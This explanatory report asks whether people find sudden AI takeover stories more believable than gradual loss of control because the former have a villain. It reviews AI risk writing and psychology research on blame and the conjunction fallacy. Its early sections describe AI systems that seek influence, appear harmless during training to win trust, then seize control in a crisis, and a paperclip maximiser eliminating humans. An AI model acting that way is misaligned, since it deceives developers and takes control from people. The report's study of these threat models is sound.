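# Why catastrophes without a villain are hard to narrate and believe

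## What is a catastrophe without a villain, and which AI stories are being compared?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe more than one way humanity could lose control of its future. In a sudden takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals quickly seize control from humans. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose control of the economy, culture and the state step by step, without anyone seizing power. A takeover has a villain, which here means an agent whose aims cause the harm, whether or not it bears anyone ill will. Gradual disempowerment is an agentless catastrophe, meaning a disaster that results from many actions, none of which aimed at it.

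History has examples of catastrophes with and without villains. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares an AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. Nobody intended the damage to the ozone layer, Chin's example of an environmental harm. People bought refrigerators and air conditioners, and the chlorofluorocarbons inside them destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere, which probably raised rates of skin cancer around the world.

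This report examines the claim that people find a sudden AI takeover more believable than a slow loss of control because the takeover has a villain. The claim has two parts, a difference in belief and its cause, and either could be wrong. People may not find a takeover more believable, or they may do so for reasons unrelated to villains, such as a gap in the argument for the slow version. Testing the claim requires knowing which stories people are comparing and what it means to find one believable.

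### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in the blog post *What failure looks like* that failure would probably look different from the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He told his own story of failure in two parts.

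Part I is about measurement. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reported crimes, profits or stated life satisfaction. It helps much less with what those numbers are supposed to represent. As institutions hand more decisions to such systems, the numbers diverge from what they represent. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and by hiding their own failures. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice and fix the measures, but this eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they leave it to trial and error as well. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, educated opinion is split on whether things are going well, and any state that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano, who called this "going out with a whimper", doubted that there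 would be any single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training a machine-learning model amounts to trying a vast number of decision procedures and keeping those that score well. A procedure that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because systems that score well get deployed and trusted. Developers could try to favour systems that seem harmless, but this would also reward systems that only seem harmless. The influence-seekers therefore spend their early years being useful. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seekers stand to gain more from controlling the aftermath than from cooperating with human institutions. Christiano called this "going out with a bang" and added a quieter variant, a "bloodless revolution",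 in which generals issue an order one day and nothing happens.

Part II therefore has agents but no mastermind. Christiano (2023) made this more explicit in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers. He granted that one AI system might scheme to outmanoeuvre humanity, but thought it more likely that AI systems would already be running factories, writing most code, making most trades and monitoring one another, and that many of them would fail at once.

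In the comments on the 2019 post, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained that Christiano's phrasing misled people into thinking that no robot armies seize control in these scenarios. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, who had taken "influence" to mean influence over people, of the kind a start-up founder needs with investors. Christiano had meant something that included control of the military. He agreed that the article had this wrong and said that Part II "really is more like Terminator". This case counts against the idea that readers always supply a villain, because the scenario contained hostile agents and a journalist retold it largely without them. It is only one article, and Christiano wondered whether Matthews had fitted the account to a narrative he already had in mind, but mild wording seems to have been enough to hide the hostile agents.

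Part I, the best-known slow story, also involves agents more than it seems to. When Shulman questioned him, Christiano said that a robot takeover would follow the whimper fairly soon, perhaps within a year or so. A later commenter quoted his clarification that the measurement problem gets locked in mainly through power-seeking by misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended). By Christiano's own account, then, the story needs something like a villain to make its ending permanent.

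### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a different distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper is about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. The decisive hypothesis is that such a catastrophe arrives as an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses human intelligence). The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

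She finds three differences between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe begins with one system, while an accumulative one begins with many systems that each cause local trouble. The superintelligence in a decisive catastrophe affects everything at once, whereas local troubles spread along particular routes, such as from automated trading into the wider economy. The superintelligence also gains power in an unchecked, self-reinforcing loop, while accumulated damage slowly weakens a society's ability to correct itself.

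An "accumulative" catastrophe can still have villains, as Kasirzadeh's own illustration shows. Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have wrecked public debate, and surveillance is everywhere. So far the decline has no villain. But cybercriminals and bioterrorists are also at work, and the end comes through an orchestrated cyberattack on power grids across three continents, followed by blackouts, market crashes, riots and war. A reader who found the story believable might be responding to its slow build-up, its fast ending or its human attackers.

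Gradual disempowerment is a clearer case of a catastrophe without a villain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI replacing human labour and thinking throughout the economy, culture and the state, which weakens people's means of holding those systems accountable, such as voting and consumer choice. The process requires only incremental improvements in AI, not a coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power.

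Kasirzadeh thinks the decisive picture has shaped how most people imagine AI catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to suggest that many specialists in AI safety debates work with too narrow a set of causal mechanisms. Vredenburgh offers this as a hunch ("I hazard"), and neither philosopher reports data on what people believe.

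### Agent, malice, speed and detail

The standard takeover story and the standard slow story are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Chin classifies six AI risks along seven dimensions, and sudden and gradual loss of control differ on most of them. In the sudden case, a single AI causes the harm along a linear causal path. In the gradual case, the harm is unintended and may come from humans or AIs. Many agents interact, and the causal path is non-linear, with feedback loops and cascades. If people believe the sudden story more, any of these differences could be the reason. Four features matter most for the claim about villains.

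The claim is about whether an agent is present. Every slow story is full of companies, governments and voters who want things, so "no agent" here means that nobody's aims explain the outcome. Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories of human extinction built on this pattern. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained online, commenting as tkgilbert, that in an "agent-agnostic" process the roles people occupy, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain more than the choices of any particular firm. Replacing the firm would leave the result much the same.

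A villain in the sense used here need not be malicious, as two thought experiments show. In the best-known one about takeover, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. Kasirzadeh stresses that such a system would do harm "not out of malice" but as a step towards its objective. She also gives an older example, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove a mathematical conjecture. An experiment that described the AI as cruel in only one of its two stories would be testing malice along with agency.

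The speed of a catastrophe can reasonably affect how people react to it. One argument in the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can understand a slow problem as it unfolds and respond better than they could today, whereas the signs of a takeover may come too late. Someone persuaded by this would worry less about gradual disempowerment even if villains had no effect on human judgement. The commentary *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* notes that "gradual" means gradual compared with the standard takeover scenario.

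Stories of sudden AI takeover may be less detailed than stories of gradual loss of control, contrary to the usual expectation. Chin observes that arguments for sudden loss of control typically leave out the physical steps to catastrophe and present it as the default result of building a superintelligence. To draw a pathway for it, Chin had to borrow from a work of fiction in which an AI makes bioweapons and drones. In the more mundane pathway for gradual loss of control, capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to live. The slow story can therefore have a sequence of steps too, but it lacks a protagonist.

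Crossing agency with speed gives four kinds of story, and none of the cells is empty.

| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent's aims bring about the harm** | The paperclip maximiser, as Kasirzadeh retells it: one system seizes the world's resources | The "bloodless revolution" of Christiano: influence-seeking systems gain control by legal or deceptive means until human orders no longer count |
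| **No agent aims at the harm** | The 2010 Flash Crash, as Chin describes it: trading algorithms set one another off and share prices collapse within minutes | Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it: people lose their economic, cultural and political hold as AI replaces them |

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 harmed markets rather than humanity's future. The leading US share indices fell and recovered in under half an hour, with almost $1 trillion in market value disappearing along the way. An official investigation traced the fall to one very large sell order and the automated selling that followed. Chin lists the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because automated trading had taken years to spread through the market. Whether the crash counts as sudden depends on when one considers it to have begun, and the same is true of Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040.

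The claim about villains is about the difference between the rows of this table. Most real comparisons are diagonal, from the paperclip maximiser to gradual disempowerment, so they change both the agent and the speed and can't separate the two effects. A better test would keep the pace and level of detail the same and change only whether the AI systems are pursuing a goal.

### Four things a study may measure

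"Credit" is just as slippery as "villain". A survey or experiment on these scenarios may be measuring any of four things.

Concreteness is how easily a reader can picture who does what, when, and with what result. Plausibility is whether the reader thinks the scenario could happen. Probability is how likely the reader thinks it is, ideally as a number. Worry, or willingness to act, is how much the scenario moves the reader to lose sleep, support a law or change careers. A person can picture killer robots in great detail, accept they are possible, put the chance at one in a thousand and give them no further thought. The same person may suspect gradual disempowerment is already under way without being able to picture it at all.

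Christiano's readers unintentionally separated some of these in their responses. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with other commenters that the post had few concrete details, but this didn't prevent him from believing its abstract stories, which he found much more compelling than the usual ones as descriptions of the future. Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, went back to the post for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it "all very vague". He treated the vagueness as evidence against the scenario and lowered his credence in it. The passage he complained about comes from Part II, the half with the agents, so having agents in a story evidently doesn't guarantee that a reader can see what they do.

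A more concrete story can also be less probable. Christiano defended his lack of specifics by arguing that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, because each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. Wei Dai, another commenter, worried instead that a vivid story might stick in a reader's mind and come to seem like the main or only danger from AI. A question about probability might not reveal this effect on attention.

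The word "risk", which appears in almost every questionnaire on the subject, adds to the confusion. Kasirzadeh counts four uses of it in the literature: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Two people who rate takeover as "the greater risk" may therefore disagree about how likely it is, because one thinks it will probably happen and the other thinks it probably won't but would be worse than the alternative if it did.

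## Why do people look for someone behind a disaster?

The idea that villains make a catastrophe more believable draws on research into how people explain events. Causal attribution is the process of deciding what or who caused an event. Agency detection is the tendency to perceive a purposeful agent behind an event or a movement. If people readily perceive agents and expect harm to come from them, a story in which nobody intends the disaster might seem incomplete, and therefore less likely to come true.

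### Triangles that fight

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes the best-known demonstration of agency detection, a film of about two and a half minutes made by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The two triangles collide several times. The disc enters the rectangle, the large triangle follows it in, and the disc gets out. At the end, the small triangle and the disc leave, and the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

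Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduates, all women, to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, usually people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story, and one of them called the large triangle "the villain".

A separate group of 36 women were told to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Because the instructions told them to see people, this figure measures how far they agreed about the triangle's character, not how many would have given it one unprompted. Half of the group thought that two men were fighting over a woman. Two participants thought that the small triangle and the disc had started the trouble by teasing the large triangle.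 Yet participants nearly always called the large triangle a bully, even when they thought it had been provoked, probably because the film shows it hitting an opponent that has stopped moving.

Another 44 women watched the film in reverse and answered some of the same questions. All but two also described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a man struggling with Fate, and in another it was a prisoner whose killer had come to his cell.

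Heider and Simmel concluded that people organise events into a story by working out their causes, with persons as the story's "causal centers". *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) still describes viewers of the original film as almost inevitably seeing rational agents with beliefs and desires, even though the paper is about the limits of this ability.

But the film strongly invites that response. The shapes move by themselves, follow one another and collide. Heider and Simmel themselves used the word "fight" for the triangles because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. When AI gradually takes over an economy's work, there is nothing similar to watch. The women could also tell a story about a triangle's grudge without believing that a triangle could bear one. The experiment shows how easily people picture events in terms of agents, which bears on concreteness,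 but not that they doubt a process when they can't find an agent in it.

### Is there an oversensitive agent detector?

In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that natural selection would have left people prone to seeing agents that aren't there, because it is safer to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder. The first mistake wastes a little effort, but the second can be fatal. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett proposed a mental mechanism that works this way. He called it a hyperactive agent detection device and used it to help explain why people believe in gods and spirits.

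The claim about villains would be easier to support if evolution had given everyone an oversensitive detector of agents. People would then find hostile machines easy to believe in for reasons unrelated to machines.

Experiments have given the proposal little support. If false alarms evolved to protect people from predators and enemies, frightened people should be especially likely to see agents who aren't there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk tested this in *The Boundary Conditions of the Hypersensitive Agency Detection Device* (2019). They put volunteers under threat in several ways and gave them tasks such as spotting a walking human figure among moving dots. Threat did not reliably increase false detections. Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Agency Detection in Predictive Minds*, sent volunteers through a virtual forest and told them how likely they were to meet someone there. People who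 expected to meet someone were more likely to report a presence, although the forest was empty. This fits a simpler account, in which people see the agents they have learned to expect.

Related studies ask people to judge whether things in nature exist for a purpose, for instance whether rain falls so that plants can grow. People accept more of these explanations when they have to hurry. Some psychologists have taken this as a sign that everyone has an underlying belief in purpose, which careful thought normally suppresses. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* gives a simpler explanation, based on two large online studies. People in a hurry accept more false explanations, and this can account for the difference. The usual rules for excluding careless participants also leave different kinds of people in the hurried and unhurried groups, so comparing the groups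 is misleading.

None of this undermines Heider and Simmel's finding that people perceive agents in shapes that move like agents. The doubtful step is inferring from it that people have an inborn mechanism that makes them perceive agents on almost no evidence, especially under threat.

### Did he mean to do it?

In a story about a slow AI disaster, the reader already knows that companies, governments and voters are involved, and only has to decide whether they meant what happened. Psychologists who study this kind of judgment have proposed an intentionality bias, a tendency to assume that an action is deliberate unless there is reason to think otherwise.

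In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) tested how people interpret sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe either an accident or a deliberate act. Participants chose the better interpretation, and half of them had to do so quickly. The hurried group judged significantly more of the actions to be intentional. Rosset proposed that people first assume an action was intentional and need more time to conclude that it was an accident.

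Rosset looked for the same pattern in two other ways. When participants described the actions in their own words, with no mention of accidents to prompt them, they gave more intentional interpretations, even for "She broke the vase". In a memory test, some participants judged whether the actions in 12 sentences were intentional, while others judged whether the same actions were pleasant. Those who judged intention remembered more of the unintentional sentences. Rosset took this as a sign that they had done extra work to override their first guess that the actions were intentional.

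Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, did not find that time pressure made participants more likely to call ambiguous actions intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones. This is hard to reconcile with Rosset's explanation, because judging an action unintentional should take longer if people must first overrule a guess that it was intentional.

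Grammar may explain part of the disagreement. *Syntax and intentionality* (Strickland, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) asked people whether the subject or the object of a sentence had acted intentionally. In "Anna bumps into Ben", Anna is the subject and Ben the object. Under time pressure, people were more likely to say that the subject had acted intentionally, as Rosset would predict, but less likely to say so of the object. The person in Rosset's example sentences is always the subject, so the apparent general habit of assuming intention could partly be a habit of reading whoever comes first in the sentence as the one in charge.

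Two accounts of the same catastrophe could make it seem more or less deliberate just because their sentences have different subjects. The subject of "The AI seized the power grid" is the AI, which readers may assume had a plan. If the account says "Competition pushed companies to automate" instead, readers are unlikely to assume that anyone planned the result. This is a guess, because Strickland and colleagues didn't study stories about AI.

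Other researchers have used film instead of language. Moore and Pope (2014) showed people a finger strapped to a key and told them that either the person pressed the key or a device pulled the finger down. Participants judged the movement intentional more often than not, although the device always caused it. But the experiment used a single film of one hand. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) used four films with two people in them, a design registered in advance and a final sample of 41 participants. The delay before the finger moved could have suggested that the person was deciding, but it had no clear effect on participants' judgements. The finger's posture did have an effect, because a bent finger looked more like someone pressing a button than a straight one. Participants also mentioned the speed of the movement and the position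 of the hand when explaining their decisions.

Tidoni and colleagues concluded that people judge intention by combining the cues in front of them with what they already believe, rather than by automatically assuming it and then correcting themselves. If they are right, whether readers see a disaster as deliberate should depend on the cues in the story, and a writer who leaves out signs of intention should be able to describe a slow catastrophe without readers assuming that someone planned it.

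### The chairman who didn't care

The catastrophes in slow AI stories are side effects. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports a study of how people judge harms of this kind. The philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about a company chairman. The vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the harm and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment.

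Of the people who read this, 82% said the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman was just as indifferent, but only 23% of these readers said he had intentionally helped the environment.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders a squad to its top. In one version, the order sends the soldiers into enemy fire and some die. Of the people who read it, 77% said he put the soldiers there intentionally. In the other version, the order takes the soldiers out of danger, and 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful leader an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful one 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional,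 with a correlation of 0.53.

Knobe's results give reason to doubt that people will see a slow story as having nobody to blame. If an AI company's chief executive heard a clear warning that the company's products would leave most people powerless, and answered that only profits mattered, many readers would probably say that he caused the harm on purpose. He would still not be a villain by the definition used here, since none of the company's aims required the harm, but readers might treat him as one. The damage to the ozone layer is a halfway case, because a manufacturer who carried on regardless after chemists published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974 looked more like Knobe's chairman.

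Later researchers have questioned what people mean when they call the harm intentional. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, found that people interpret the question differently in the two versions. In the helpful version they take it to ask whether the chairman was trying to help, or why he acted, and in the harmful version whether he went ahead knowing that harm would follow. On this reading, the 82% mostly meant, correctly, that he had acted knowingly, and they needn't have thought that he wanted to damage the environment.

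A decision-maker's character also affects whether people see a side effect as intentional. In *Inferences about character and motive influence intentionality attributions about side effects*, Hughes and Trafimow (2012) described the decision-maker in positive terms and found that good side effects seemed more intentional than bad ones, the opposite of Knobe's pattern. Knobe's chairman shows his character when he says that he doesn't care. Many of the people in slow AI stories are worried about what is happening but carry on because their competitors would otherwise overtake them. That makes them less like the chairman and may make it harder to tell the story as one of guilt.

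### When there is nobody to blame

People who can't find a human to blame for a disaster may blame God instead. In *Blaming God for Our Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2010) had people read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water suddenly rises. Versions of the story differed in whether the family drowned or only lost their lunch, and in whether a worker at a dam upstream caused the flood. People were most inclined to attribute the flood to God when the family died and no dam worker was to blame.

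This experiment fits the claim about villains better than the moving triangles do, because the need for an agent grows with the harm and shrinks when a human agent is available. Gray and Wegner also compared American states and found more belief in God where people suffered more, by measures such as infant mortality and violent crime. That comparison is weaker evidence, since states differ in many other ways. The experiment is limited because people who already believe in God have a ready explanation for a flood, and it isn't obvious what a reader without that belief would use instead.

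In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), Rothschild, Landau and colleagues showed that people may want a culprit for at least two reasons. Participants who were told that their own way of life had caused environmental damage felt guilty, and blaming someone else relieved the guilt. Those who were told that the causes were unknown felt less in control, and having a culprit restored some sense of order. Both explanations increased scapegoating. In a further study, participants first had a chance to feel morally good or in control. Feeling morally good mainly reduced scapegoating caused by guilt, while feeling in control mainly reduced scapegoating caused by uncertainty.

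Gradual disempowerment could provoke both reactions. It has no single cause that a reader can point to, and the reader may use AI at work and buy the products it makes. But the participants in these studies took the damage as given and looked for someone to blame. People can scapegoat an oil company for a polluted river without doubting that the river is polluted. Similarly, a reader could accept that people were losing control of the economy and blame the technology companies.

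People may expect a more harmful event to have a bigger cause. Leman and Cinnirella (2007), in *A Major Event Has a Major Cause*, gave people accounts of an attack on the president of an invented country. People were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy when the president died than when he survived, although the gunman's actions were otherwise alike. The same gunman could have killed or missed him, so the outcome alone was little evidence of how many people were behind the attack.

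Leman and Cinnirella tested whether people think a large effect needs a large cause. Every version had an assassin, so they didn't test whether people prefer an agent to no agent. Such a tendency could make people favour a superintelligence over office software as the cause of humanity's ruin. It could just as well make them favour the slow account, since a change in the entire world economy is also a very large cause. Which one they favour depends on whether they picture that economy as one big thing or as many small purchases.

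### Is a harm worse when humans cause it?

If people look for culprits, they may also be more upset by a harm that has one. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) ran four experiments for *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* and found that people judged the same damage more negatively when humans had caused it. Siegrist (2018) showed the wording of one comparison in a talk. In both versions, a large amount of oil leaks into the sea and kills more than 1,200 birds, but in one the oil comes from a drilling platform and in the other it seeps naturally through cracks in the seabed. People thought the spill from the platform was worse.

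Siegrist and Sütterlin explained the difference by the affect heuristic, a habit of judging a risk by the feelings its source arouses. Another of their comparisons supports this explanation, because people given identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power judged nuclear power more harshly. Humans build both, so human involvement alone can't explain the harsher judgment.

The oil platform story has no villain either. Nobody on the platform wants to kill birds, and the text doesn't mention a mistake. The human version only adds that the leak came from a human activity. In this sense, gradual disempowerment and a sudden takeover by a system that humans had built would both be human-caused. If people react more strongly to human-caused harm than to natural harm, they should react more strongly to both AI stories than to a story of natural harm, and the experiments give no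 reason to expect a larger effect for one AI story than the other.

They also measured how bad the spill seemed, not whether people believed in it. The birds were dead in both versions.

### Gilbert's argument about climate change

In a July 2006 *Los Angeles Times* article titled *If Only Gay Sex Caused Global Warming*, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert asked why Americans were so little alarmed by climate change. He argued that the human brain responds strongly to four kinds of threat, and that global warming is none of them.

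Global warming has no villain, because nobody is warming the planet in order to hurt people. Gilbert compared anthrax, which terrorists had used in 2001, with influenza, which killed far more people every year but frightened people less. Global warming also doesn't offend people's sense of decency, as some harmless behaviour does. In 2006 it seemed to threaten the future more than the present. It also happens slowly, so people get used to changes they would never accept overnight.

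Someone could write almost the same article as Gilbert's about gradual disempowerment. But climate change, like most slow AI stories, is gradual and has no villain, so Gilbert couldn't say which of the two mattered.

The pandemic of 2020 suggests that an abrupt and deadly threat can alarm people without a villain. The coronavirus had no aims and no face, but it arrived within weeks, and governments closed schools, borders and businesses across much of the world. People argued about who was responsible, but they were alarmed before there was any agreement on a culprit.

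Twenty years of polling on climate change give a more direct check. The *Climate Change in the American Mind* surveys, run by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found in 2024 and 2025 that about seven in ten Americans thought global warming was happening and about six in ten thought humans were mostly responsible. Slightly more than six in ten were at least somewhat worried, including roughly three in ten who were very worried. Concern is often higher outside the United States. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reported on a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 89% wanted their government to do more and 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming.

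Most people believe in climate change, a slow catastrophe that nobody intended, and most of them worry about it. People clearly don't need a villain to believe in a catastrophe. Novelists and campaigners can cast oil companies as villains, and some people may worry because of that, but a survey respondent can agree that the planet is getting warmer without blaming an oil company.

Gilbert was writing more about alarm and action than about belief, and his argument holds up better there. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 which issues should be top priorities for the president and Congress, fewer than four in ten chose climate change, which put it near the bottom of the list. People seem able to accept a danger, worry about it and still put the economy first. This fits Gilbert's explanation, but it also fits the more ordinary one that cutting emissions costs money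 now and mostly benefits other people later.

The political divide is another problem for his explanation. Most Democrats in the United States worry about global warming and most Republicans don't. The danger is equally faceless for both, so its facelessness can't explain why they disagree. Party loyalty, trust in scientists and the news people follow are more likely explanations.

Climate change is an imperfect comparison for AI. Scientists have measured rising temperatures for more than a century, and people have heard about the results for decades, but no such record exists for human loss of control to AI. Climate change shows that people can come to believe in a slow catastrophe with no villain once the evidence is plentiful and familiar, but they may judge one differently when the main evidence is an argument about the future.

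### From blame to belief

Almost all the experiments on agents and harm start after the harm has happened. The environment has been damaged, a family has drowned, or oil has killed birds. Participants then say who was responsible, whether that person meant it, or how bad it was. We can't tell from these answers whether participants would have thought the event likely beforehand, and we need that evidence to test the claim about villains.

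People's tendency to blame someone for a disaster may also affect which disasters they believe are likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will lose control of its future, and a 70% chance that, if it does, AI systems with hostile aims will be responsible. To be consistent, she must give a 7% chance to losing control with a villain and a 3% chance to losing it without one. A person who would nearly always find a villain after such a disaster should therefore think beforehand that a disaster with a villain is more likely than one without.

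However, the experiments don't provide the 70%. Scapegoating in the studies by Rothschild and colleagues came from guilt and a lost sense of control, which people may not feel about a disaster that hasn't happened. Knobe's participants blamed a particular man after reading his own words. People who read about a drowned family may want someone to answer for the deaths, a wish they wouldn't have if they were only estimating the risk of a flood. People can also be inconsistent, insisting after a disaster that somebody must have planned it when they would earlier have dismissed that idea as a conspiracy theory.

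Only one set of studies here, *Predicting Premeditation* (Burns, Caruso and Bartels, 2012), directly compares the past with the future. It tested whether the same action seems more intentional before it happens than afterwards. In one study, 472 people imagined a game in which a stranger picks a fair die, rolls it and wins or loses money for both of them. Some imagined the game taking place yesterday and others tomorrow, and all of them knew which number the die would show. They rated how far the stranger was trying to roll that number, although nobody can control a fair die. Ratings were slightly higher for tomorrow's roll than for yesterday's, and the difference was clear only for a losing number. Whether the number won or lost money mattered far more, accounting for about 23% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 2% for whether the roll was in the past or the future.

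The researchers then used a real deadline, the American tax filing date of 15 April. They asked 416 people, either 8 to 10 days before it or 8 to 10 days after it, what share of incorrect tax returns were deliberately wrong. People asked before the date gave a higher share, were angrier and wanted harsher punishment. In the last study, 119 people read about Gertrude, an elderly woman who gives her husband the wrong medicine and kills him. She has poor eyesight and the label has small print, but her marriage is unhappy and his life insurance is large. People thought it more likely that she meant to kill him when the death was set next month than when it was set last month. Stronger negative feelings about the future death partly explained the difference.

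Burns and colleagues therefore give some reason to think people look for intentions in future harms at least as readily as in past ones. For AI, this could work against the claim about villains. A reader who imagines companies handing control to machines ten years from now might suspect that the companies intend it, and the slow story would then have a culprit without any change to the text. The studies didn't test whether the culprit would also make the story more believable. The participants already knew that Gertrude's husband would die, and nobody asked them how likely that was.

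## Does a detailed story seem more probable than it is?

The experiments on blame rarely asked people how likely a disaster was, but other psychologists have varied the description of an event to see whether people's estimates of its probability change. One of their best-known findings is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more probable than a broader event that includes it. For instance, an AI takeover by cyberattack can't be more probable than an AI takeover by any means. If people often make this mistake, a takeover story could seem more probable than it is because its author has described how the takeover happens.

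### An invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated how likely it was that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend all relations. The second can't be more probable, because relations are suspended in every future in which both things happen. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

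The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but a 0.36% chance to the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the difference was smaller here because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption will probably think of high prices anyway. Students likewise gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

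Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are to happen. A Russian invasion of Poland would quite probably have ended diplomatic relations, and thinking of this leads people to raise their estimate for the whole scenario, which includes the improbable invasion.

An added detail is more likely to make a story seem probable when it seems connected to the outcome. When students read about Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack was still Mr F.'s but the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

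One experiment tested the effect of adding a motive, which stories with villains usually have. Students read about a Mr P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. One was that he had killed an employee, and half of the students saw it with the added words "to prevent him from talking to the police". Without those words, 23% of students ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict. With them, 50% did, even though the added motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence.

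According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to people immediately. In the usual takeover story, the AI removes humans because they might switch it off. This motive could make the takeover seem much more likely to someone who has never heard the argument, but it should have less effect on someone who already knows it.

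These experiments support only part of the claim about villains. Mr P. is a possible killer in both versions, so the students' answers show the effect of adding a motive, not of adding an agent. The earthquake in California had no motive, and it still made the flood seem more likely. A story about a slow AI catastrophe could seem more likely in the same way if its author explained each cause, for example that governments which no longer depend on workers' taxes have less reason to listen to workers.

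### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

Critics of the conjunction fallacy often suggest that participants misunderstand the question. Someone who sees both versions might take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, notes in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that this misreading can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one version.

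But this design also means that no forecaster judged the detailed scenario more probable than the simple one. Forecasters who read about Poland may have been reminded of a serious possibility that the others had overlooked, and reasonably taken it into account. If so, the estimate for the simple scenario was too low, and the estimate for the detailed one may not have been too high. The two groups were inconsistent either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. People should distrust detailed takeover stories if detail makes them overconfident, but if a lack of detail makes them overlook possibilities, they should look harder for ways a slow loss of control could happen.

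The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many men out of 100, instead of the probability of a single event. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman also found that asking about numbers of people reduced the error. Asking about frequencies is little help with AI, because there is only one future and we have no sample of civilisations to count.

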